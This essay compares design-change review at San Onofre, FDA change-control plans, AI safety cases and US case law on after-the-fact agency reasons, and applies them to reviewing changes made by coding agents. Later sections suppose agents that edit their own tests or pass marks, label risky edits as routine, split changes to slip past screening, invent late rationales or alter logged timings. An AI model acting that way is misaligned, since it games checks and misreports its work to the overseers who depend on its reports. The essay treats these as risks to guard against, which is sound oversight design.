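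On 31 January 2012, after 11 months of operation, a tube in Unit 3 leaked. The release was tiny, with an estimated dose to a member of the public of 0.00005 millirem, against a yearly limit of 100 (Dapas, Dean and Tracy, 2015, *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation*). The damage to the generators was much more serious. More than 100 tubes had been rubbing against one another, and eight failed pressure tests. Unit 2, which was already shut for refuelling, had unexpected wear too. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Issues Notice of Violation for San Onofre*, Edison closed both reactors for good in June 2013 after concluding that further repairs and a restart would cost too much.

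### What the evaluation left out

Edison's screening identified three changes for full evaluation, all of them to engineers' calculation methods. Edison therefore answered "N/A" to the evaluation's first seven criteria and "no", with an explanation, to the eighth. The project had a budget of about $680 million, but Edison had screened out every physical difference between the old and new generators as not adverse.

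The inspector general compared the document with the plant's safety report and found at least 14 other changed methods that the screening did not list. Some conclusions also had too little support for a reader to judge them. The blogger steamshovel2002 (2014) quotes blunter criticism from NRC's own experts in *NRC OIG's San Onofre Inspection Quotes*. One complained of unsupported general statements, such as a claim that the new materials were a "vast improvement": "Just stating these types of conclusions does not make it so". The experts most often criticized Edison for redoing analyses to show that the plant still met its requirements and then treating the changes as harmless. Under the guidance, each of these changes should have gone to a full evaluation because it needed a new analysis, as with the pump.

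One of the three evaluations that Edison did write used the wrong test. The engineers had switched stress-analysis programs, from ANSYS to ABAQUS. Edison argued that the two programs' results were within 1% of each other, which would justify adjusting a method but not replacing it. NRC recorded a minor violation because it saw no reasonable likelihood that the switch would have needed approval. Its later documents are inconsistent about the basis for that judgment. NRC's *Revised Director's Decision Under 10 CFR 2.206* (2015) states that Edison had shown earlier approval of ABAQUS for the intended application, but NRC (2016) notes that Edison's examples included three research reports, which are not approvals.

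Three NRC inspectors had reviewed the evaluation in 2009, around the time installation began, and raised no objection. It was one of 35 items they sampled at San Onofre. The inspector mainly responsible for it was on about his second inspection of this kind and remembered spending two or three days on it. The NRC Office of the Inspector General concluded that there was no assurance the team had been right to accept Edison's view that no amendment was needed. NRC staff nevertheless decided in 2015 that this view was consistent with the rule. They chose not to investigate whether the gaps in the paperwork would have changed that conclusion, since the plant had already closed.

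### What a perfect evaluation would still have missed

None of these omissions caused the leak. Mitsubishi's computer model had miscalculated the flow of steam and water around the tubes, so conditions inside the real generators were harsher than the designers expected. The supports were too weak for those conditions, and the U-shaped tops of the tubes began to vibrate within their own plane. Dapas and colleagues describe this as the first known case in a nuclear steam generator. Designers had guarded against sideways vibration, which is more likely, and assumed that the same measures would prevent in-plane vibration too.

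Dapas and colleagues argue that 10 CFR 50.59 is not a way of verifying a design, because engineers are supposed to establish that a change is safe before they ask whether it needs approval. This seems right about the form. Even if Edison had listed all 14 missing methods and supported every sentence with a reference, its evaluation would still have relied on the wrong flow figures.

Someone might still have found the error. According to NRC (2013), Edison's staff repeatedly questioned the flow model and its results before accepting the design. Mitsubishi's consultants also raised concerns, but Mitsubishi did not rigorously evaluate all of them. After the leak, an NRC researcher's independent flow model disagreed with Edison's. A separate regulation on design control already requires a check by people other than the original designers, and NRC attributed the leak to Edison's failure to verify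 the design. An independent calculation in 2008 might have exposed the flow error, though perhaps not the danger of a vibration that nobody had seen before.

A licence amendment might also have helped. NRC's former administrator for the region said that reviewers would have questioned a design limit that allowed the mixture around the tubes to be up to 95% steam by volume, when no other plant went above 90%. An outsider can notice such a difference without redoing any calculations. But he said this after the failure, when people already knew where to look. NRC's former head of reactor regulation disagreed, saying that the process exists to decide who must approve a change and "is not going to stop a licensee from buying bad equipment".

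### Design changes in medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software that helps to diagnose disease. Since 2 February 2026, manufacturers have had to follow its Quality Management System Regulation, which takes most of its requirements from the international standard ISO 13485. Before a design change takes effect, the manufacturer must assess how much the change matters for the device's function, performance, usability, safety and intended use. It must then review the change, verify that the design still meets its specification, validate where appropriate that the device still works for its users, and approve the result. The review must consider devices already delivered. The manufacturer must keep the records for at least the device's lifetime, or for at least two years after release if that is longer.

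The earlier FDA rule required each design review to include someone not directly responsible for the stage under review. ISO 13485 requires representatives of the functions concerned and "other specialist personnel", which is a weaker guarantee of independence. Companies can still choose to include such an independent reviewer, and the San Onofre case suggests that they should.

Manufacturers also have to decide whether a change needs a new submission to FDA. For most moderate-risk devices, a submission is required if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If the manufacturer decides that the change couldn't, it keeps its written reasons on file. As in the nuclear rule, the party that wants to make the change is the first to judge whether the change needs permission.

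This arrangement suits AI poorly, because a company may want to retrain its software on new data every few months. In December 2022, Congress gave FDA the power to authorise a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes future changes and how it will test them. FDA reviews the plan with the device. Its guidance for AI-enabled software, which it finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, recommends that a plan have three parts. The example here is an invented program that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans.

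| Part of the plan | What it contains | The stroke program |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes the manufacturer intends to make | Retrain the program to read scans from two more makes of scanner |
| Modification protocol | The data, retraining method, tests, pass marks and release procedure | Test on 1,000 scans kept out of training; release only if the program finds at least 92% of strokes on every make, with no more false alarms than before |
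| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined, and how the protocol controls the risks | More hospitals can use it, but it may get worse on older scanners, so the test includes them |

If the retrained program finds 93% of strokes on every make and meets the limit on false alarms, the manufacturer can release it without another submission. If the program finds only 91%, the manufacturer cannot do this, however well it explains the shortfall. The manufacturer also cannot use the plan to have the program start looking for tumours, because that would change the device's intended use.

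The plan therefore sets the standard in advance, using numbers instead of phrases such as "more than minimal". But it covers only changes the manufacturer could foresee and describe precisely. The 92% figure is also only as reliable as the 1,000 scans. If these came mostly from large hospitals, the program could pass and still fail in small ones.

NRC is considering something similar for calculations. In July 2026 it proposed letting owners change some analytical methods without approval if they use an NRC-approved programme for checking that their models are accurate, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. NRC would then review the process for testing models more than each model. The flow model at San Onofre was wrong, which is a reason to be strict about that process. The chairman expected the commission to consider a final version around the end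 of 2026 or early in 2027.

### What a software team could borrow

Screening out most changes before full evaluation is the easiest part to copy. A team that receives 320 changes a day from its agents can't evaluate each one in depth. If it screened them all and 1% needed a full evaluation, as at a reactor, it would have to evaluate about three a day. The team should write its own screening questions before the agent starts work. For an online shop, the questions might cover whether a change could charge a customer the wrong amount, expose personal data or be hard to undo.

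The eighth nuclear criterion also belongs on the list, because an agent can edit the tests used to judge its work. A change to a test, a benchmark or a pass mark would then need a person's approval even if the product stayed the same. The agent might have a good reason for the change, but the team should examine that reason before relying on the new results.

A predetermined plan would suit small, frequent changes. The shop could let an agent set the lifetime of its price cache between 10 and 120 seconds, provided that responses stay under 100 milliseconds in a replay of real traffic and no customer sees a price more than five minutes old. The agent could then adjust the lifetime every night without review. A person would have to review a lifetime of 600 seconds or a new kind of cache. The rationale for each nightly change could be two lines long, because the team would already have debated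 the limits.

Independent review is harder to apply to AI-made changes, because a second reader of the same document may repeat the first reader's mistake. The useful check at San Onofre was a separate model of the flow. When an agent makes a change, someone else should read its explanation and also choose the test data or write the load test.

Keeping records for the life of the system is easy by comparison, but they help only if somebody reads them. The NRC Office of the Inspector General looked at the 21 most recent updates to safety reports in two NRC branches and found that staff had reviewed only five within the required 90 days. Nine took more than a year. In October 2016, NRC headquarters stopped reviewing the summaries of changes that owners still had to send every two years.

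### Safety cases for AI models

AI laboratories have begun to write justifications for a much larger decision, whether to use or release a new model. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British offshore oil operators have had to write them since the 1990s, after the fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the company introducing safety cases and requiring review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and then to release. These stages resemble the nuclear filter in that they require justification before more people are exposed to the risk.

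*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes four kinds of safety argument. A developer might argue that a model is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that controls such as monitoring would stop it, or that it would behave well even if it could do harm. The fourth kind relies on the judgment of other AI systems that have earned trust. The first kind depends on tests of what the model can do. If those tests underestimate the model, the error carries through every later step, as the error in the flow figures carried through Edison's evaluation.

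People who write safety cases also want to reach a particular conclusion. So do people who write most design rationales, but the pressure is greater when a product launch depends on the answer. A laboratory could ask a second team, with the same access to the model and the logs, to write the strongest case against release. Edison's engineers and Mitsubishi's consultants had the material for such a document in 2008, but nobody was assigned to write it.

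### Volume, box-ticking and the incentive to call a change minor

NRC's procedure allowed 172 to 212 hours for the San Onofre inspection, which covered 35 items, or five to six hours per item. At that rate, a team would need more than 1,500 hours to inspect a single day's 320 changes. NRC inspects only a sample, probably about 1% of a two-reactor plant's screenings over three years. Software teams have an advantage because a program can check every diff for certain facts, such as whether it touches the payment code, although it can't easily detect that a harmless-looking number controls how old a price may be.

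People can also treat the required questions as a formality. Inspectors at San Onofre accepted seven answers of "N/A", and an agent could easily produce eight fluent paragraphs with no more substance. Vague criteria make this worse. The NRC Office of the Inspector General describes an inspector with more than ten years' experience who went back to the original rulemaking documents to find out what "more than minimal" meant. NRC's former head of reactor regulation defended the process, arguing that if it were unsound, problems would have appeared at many plants and not just one. That is a fair point about safety, but it is weaker evidence that the written evaluations are good, because a poor evaluation of a sound design does no visible harm.

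The incentive to classify a change as minor may be the hardest problem to solve. KPBS's *Inspector Faults Regulator On San Onofre Nuclear Plant Review* notes that a licence amendment can take months or years and may involve public hearings. An owner therefore has a strong reason to conclude that it doesn't need one. After the leak, some members of the public suspected that Edison had designed the generators to avoid NRC's review. The guidance openly allows an owner to redesign a change so that it can go ahead without approval. Dapas and colleagues see no safety concern in this, because a change that stays within the criteria is one that NRC has already decided to tolerate. Their argument is sound if the owner applies the criteria correctly, and the prospect of a long review may push designers towards safer options.

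An agent whose training rewards merged changes could have a similar incentive. It might describe a risky edit as routine tidying, or split a large change into small ones that each pass the screening. The team could have a separate program or person categorize each change, and could regularly select some of the "minor" ones for a full evaluation. It should also assess related changes together, as FDA's guidance recommends for the modifications in a plan, because ten individually harmless changes can raise a value from 60 seconds to 600.

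## The legal rule against after-the-fact and pretextual reasons

American regulators have to justify their decisions to the courts, much as nuclear plant owners have to justify their changes to a regulator. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a court must set aside a federal agency's decision if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". Judges mostly decide this by examining the agency's written reasons, and they generally count only the reasons it gave when it acted. They have therefore had to decide how to treat reasons that an agency gives later or that conceal its real ones.

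The agency publishes its decision with an explanation and keeps an administrative record, which is the material it considered. If someone harmed by the decision sues, the judges compare the explanation with the record. They ask whether the reasons are sound, not whether they would have made the same choice. If the reasons are not sound, the court usually sends the decision back to the agency, which lawyers call a remand.

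### From Chenery to State Farm

The rule about timing takes its name from the Supreme Court's *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943). While a utility holding company was seeking approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to reorganise, its managers bought some of its preferred stock. The SEC approved a plan that converted everyone else's preferred stock into shares of the new company but made the managers surrender theirs for what they had paid plus interest. The SEC reasoned that principles already established by the courts required this, but the Supreme Court found that they did not. The SEC might have defended the order as a safeguard for investors, but the Court held this immaterial because the SEC had not made the findings to support that defence.

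The SEC then decided the case again and reached the same result, this time relying on its own experience and the purposes of the statute. The Supreme Court upheld the new order in 1947, in an opinion by Justice Murphy, so the managers had gained a four-year delay.

In *Burlington Truck Lines, Inc. v. United States* (1962), the Supreme Court held that courts may not accept lawyers' "post hoc rationalizations" for what an agency did. A union boycott had disrupted the transfer of freight between small Nebraska trucking firms and the larger carriers that took it to other states. The small firms set up a new company, and the Interstate Commerce Commission gave it permission to carry the freight itself. Rival carriers objected that the Commission could have ordered the boycotting carriers to resume service instead, but the Commission's decision barely addressed this objection. In court, the Commission's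 lawyers argued that such an order would not have worked, and the Court replied that the Commission had never found this.

*Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971) concerned a decision with no stated reasons. The Secretary of Transportation had approved federal money for a motorway through a park in Memphis, although the law forbade this if there was a "feasible and prudent" alternative. When residents sued, the government submitted sworn statements written for the lawsuit. The Supreme Court rejected these as after-the-fact reasons and told the lower court to examine the full record from the time of the decision. It added that judges should normally avoid questioning officials about their thinking, and that if an agency has made formal findings, judges need strong evidence of bad faith before doing so.

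In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court set out what counts as an adequate reason. A federal agency had required new cars to have either airbags or automatic seat belts, then cancelled the rule before it took effect. It explained that carmakers planned to fit nearly all their cars with automatic belts that people could detach, so the rule might save few lives. The Court pointed out that this was an objection to detachable belts and did not explain why the agency shouldn't require airbags. The carmakers' lawyers offered reasons in court, but the Court rejected them because they came after the agency's decision. According to the Court, an agency must examine the relevant data and show a rational connection between the facts and its choice. It acts arbitrarily if it entirely overlooks an important aspect of the problem.

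The seat belt case gives a reviewer of AI-made changes grounds for objecting to what a rationale leaves out. If the shop's agent rejects an index on one column and never considers an index on two, the reviewer can send the change back even if every sentence in the rationale is accurate.

### The census question

In 2018, Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross decided to ask everyone in the 2020 census whether they were citizens. His only stated reason was that the Justice Department had requested the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. States and campaign groups sued. Chief Justice Roberts wrote the Supreme Court's opinion in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019).

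The Court ruled for Ross on whether the evidence supported his decision to add the citizenship question. Without the question, the Census Bureau would have had to estimate the citizenship of about 35 million people, compared with 13.8 million if the census asked. The Bureau still preferred to rely on existing government records, partly because it expected the question to reduce responses from noncitizen households by 5.1%. Roberts held that Ross, as Secretary, could choose between these imperfect options because he had considered the evidence and explained his decision.

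But Ross lost on whether the reason was genuine. The government first submitted an incomplete record and later agreed to add more than 12,000 pages. The added pages showed that Ross began working on the question about a week after taking office, with no sign that he was thinking about voting rights. His policy director did not know why he wanted it and saw it as his job to "find the best rationale". Commerce officials first tried to get a request from the Department of Homeland Security and from an immigration office in the Justice Department. The Justice Department eventually sent a letter that drew heavily on material from Commerce, then declined to discuss other ways of getting the data.

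Roberts concluded that the stated reason was contrived, and the Court sent the decision back. He did not hold that the citizenship question itself was unlawful. But the government had said it needed to finalise the forms by the end of June, the month of the ruling, and it soon dropped the question from the 2020 census.

### Ending DACA

A year later, in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), Roberts applied the rule against after-the-fact reasons to the department's decision to end DACA. The programme let about 700,000 people who had entered the country illegally as children live and work there temporarily. The department ended it in 2017, saying that the Attorney General considered it unlawful. When a judge asked for a fuller explanation, a new Secretary let the original decision stand and added immigration policy reasons.

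The Court refused to consider the added reasons. An agency that gets a second chance may elaborate on its original reason, or it may make a new decision for new reasons, following the procedures a new decision requires. The department had chosen to defend its original decision, so it could not rely on new reasons. Its original reason failed because the department had not considered keeping the programme's protection from deportation without the work permits and other benefits, even if parts of the programme were unlawful. It had also overlooked the people who had planned their lives around the programme.

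The table applies the rules from these cases to the second shop's cache. The agent's stated reason is that an index reached only 140 milliseconds.

| Situation | What a court generally does | The cache |
|---|---|---|
| The stated reason fails, but a better one exists | Sends the decision back | A correctly built index reaches 50 milliseconds, though the cache would also protect the database during a sale |
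| The agency explains its stated reason more fully | Considers the explanation | The agent links to the index's raw timings |
| The agency's lawyers offer a new reason | Ignores it | During review, the agent brings up the sale for the first time |
| The agency decides again for a new reason | Reviews the new decision | The agent submits a new pull request with a test that simulates the sale |
| The agency also had unstated reasons | Accepts an adequate stated one | The agent also tends to copy neighbouring files |
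| There are strong signs of bad faith | May look beyond the record | The log shows that the agent altered the index's timings |

### Reasons for the rule and objections to it

Stack (2007) points out in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* that courts regularly uphold laws on grounds that Congress never stated, and that an appeal court may uphold a correct judgment that rests on the wrong reasons. Stack argues that agencies are different because they use power that Congress has delegated to them, and the Constitution allows this only if they state their grounds for using it. The rule also ensures that officials who answer to the public have adopted the reasons, instead of leaving them to lawyers. And it gives agencies cause to think before they act, since they know they will have to defend their first explanation.

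*Reasoned Explanation and Political Accountability in the Roberts Court* (Eidelson, 2021) emphasises politics more. By saying that the law required it to end DACA, the administration avoided some of the blame for choosing to end it. Eidelson thinks the Court made the administration start again so that the public could respond to an openly made choice. On this view, an administration that gives a false reason misleads voters as well as judges. Eidelson worked on the DACA case for some of the programme's defenders, but he grants that some objections to this use of the courts have force.

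*Chenery Unmasked* argues that the rule on timing is too rigid, because late reasons are sometimes sensible and courts already evade the rule when it gets in their way. It proposes that judges decide case by case. The first *Chenery* case gives this proposal some support, since the remand led to the same outcome. The census case counts against it because the government dropped the question. Judges can't always tell in advance whether a remand will change the outcome, which is an argument for a firm rule, though probably not for applying it to trivial mistakes.

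Pretext review faces a more basic objection, which is that if a stated reason is good enough to support a decision, it should not matter whether the official believed it. Justice Clarence Thomas took this position in the census case, in a partial dissent that two other justices joined. He warned that opponents of any policy would now have an incentive to build stories of bad faith out of officials' emails. Officials nearly always have mixed motives, and Roberts accepted that unstated political reasons do not invalidate a decision. But he answered that the Voting Rights Act was the only reason Ross gave, and that it explained almost nothing about what Ross did. He wrote that judicial review would become "an empty ritual" if courts accepted such explanations.

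In 2024 the Supreme Court stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. Bolinder (2026), in *Dodging Chevron's Redux*, argues that judges should still defer heavily when reviewing an agency's policy reasons, so that they do not substitute their own preferences for the agency's.

### Agencies that get their reasons from an AI

Judge McMahon's 2026 opinion in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* shows how these rules apply when an AI supplies the reasons. In April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), worth over $100 million. Two officials from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House cost-cutting office, had chosen most of the grants to cancel.

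NEH's staff had already rated grants for their connection to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which the president had ordered agencies to stop funding. One of the DOGE officials took the grants that staff had marked as unconnected, pasted their short descriptions into ChatGPT, and asked of each, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He did not define DEI. The answer had to be under 120 characters and begin with "Yes" or "No", followed by a brief explanation. The results went into a spreadsheet column headed "DEI Rationale".

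One grant was for a history of how the plastics industry persuaded cities to change their building codes. ChatGPT answered yes, restated the description and added "#DEI". The prompt made this sort of answer likely because it required ChatGPT to write its verdict before its explanation, so the explanation could only defend that verdict. McMahon also suspected that ChatGPT had inferred what the officials wanted to hear, which is plausible but untested. Somebody could test this by supplying a definition of DEI, asking for the case against the label, and counting how many answers changed.

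NEH's acting chairman did not know that an AI had written the rationales. He objected that some of them identified no connection to DEI, and the two officials overruled him. DOGE staff added his typed signature to one version of the cancellation letter, which gave different reasons, including the president's agenda and fiscal priorities.

None of this was in the 27 documents the government first gave the court as its record. In December 2025 McMahon ruled that the record was incomplete and that the government could not supplement it with after-the-fact reasons. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents, which revealed the use of ChatGPT. In May 2026 she held the cancellations unlawful because they violated the Constitution and DOGE had no authority to make them. She did not base that ruling on the quality of the reasons, so the case is a better precedent for disclosing an AI's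 role than for judging its explanations.

Other agencies plan to use AI earlier in the process. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the Department of Transportation intended to draft rules with Google's Gemini. Its top lawyer told staff that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and that "good enough" would do. One employee said the presenter at a demonstration called most of a rule's preamble, where an agency sets out its reasons, "word salad" that Gemini could write. According to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), a summary of Bloomberg's reporting, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention already uses AI to judge whether members of the public support a proposed rule.

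The *Chenery* rule does little to prevent this. If Gemini writes the preamble before the department publishes the regulation, the reasons are on time, even if no official thought of them. A post on the blog Notice & Comment concludes that the head of the Environmental Protection Agency could not tighten the limit on ozone by citing ChatGPT's plausible reasons alone, because the agency would need a thorough record to support them. But another contributor to the blog expects that judges will seldom ask how AI was used if the published explanation is adequate on its face.

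Ascher and Lewis argue in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI* that the law already requires more. Agencies that rely on a mathematical model have to explain its assumptions and defend its methods, so they think an agency that relies on a language model should explain how it chose the model, prompted it and checked the output. They doubt that a person who merely approves the result has considered the problem as the law requires. A DOGE proposal allowed 12 minutes for a person to review each AI-written plan to cut regulations and 0.01 seconds for each public comment.

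The Center for Progressive Reform sees a further problem for judges, since a model's stated reason may not be its real one. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (Ascher, 2026) recommends showing the prompts to whoever reviews the output. This would help most with pretext, because a log of prompts would preserve an instruction such as "Write the strongest case for ending this rule", which is much the same as "find the best rationale".

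### How far the rule suits a coding agent

A late reason from a coding agent deserves even more suspicion than one from a government agency. An agency's lawyers need time to prepare a new argument and can credibly make only so many, while a coding agent can produce ten in a minute. If the reviewer rejects each reason until one sounds right, the accepted reason has been selected in the same way as the luckiest of 50 useless changes. The team should keep every reason the coding agent offered, in order, and prevent it from overwriting the first.

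Sending a change back to an AI agent is also a much weaker remedy than a court's remand to a government agency. A remand can take an agency years to resolve, and an official has to take responsibility for the new decision. The AI agent can resubmit the same diff with a better rationale almost immediately, so the team has to ask for new work if sending the change back is to achieve anything. If the agent now says the cache is for the sale, it should simulate the sale's traffic with the cache and with a properly built index.

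The legal rule also depends on a record. An agency routinely produces letters and memos, and a court can order it to hand over what it left out of the record. A coding agent has such a record only if software saves its log. In the NEH and census cases, the party whose reasons were in doubt initially chose what went into the record. Neither the agent nor the developer who wants its change merged should be able to choose what goes into the log.

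The order of events in an agent's log can show that a stated reason came after the decision, as the emails did in Ross's case. If the agent finished the cache before it opened the specification it cites, the specification did not prompt the choice. This check takes minutes, but if the agent opened the specification first, that does not prove the specification prompted the choice.

Judges stop short of probing further for reasons that do not apply to AI agents. Questioning a Secretary about his motives intrudes on another branch of government, and nobody can rerun 2017 without the Justice Department's letter and see whether his decision changes. A team with the budget for the runs can remove a stated reason and rerun the agent, even without evidence of bad faith.

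The argument from accountability applies less well to AI agents. An agent does not lose an election or a job when its reasons turn out to be false, so Stack's requirement that a responsible official adopt the reasons would have to apply to the developer who merges the change. Like the acting chairman's typed signature, an approval click is weak evidence that a person has adopted the reasons.

The strict rule would often create needless work for an ordinary merge. If the agent's first reason for the cache was poor but the reviewer has checked its second and found it sound, there is no benefit in making the agent resubmit the change. The reviewer can merge it and record the second reason as a later addition, with its date. When the team decides whether to let the agent merge its own changes, it should look at the agent's first reasons, because nobody will be there to ask for a second.
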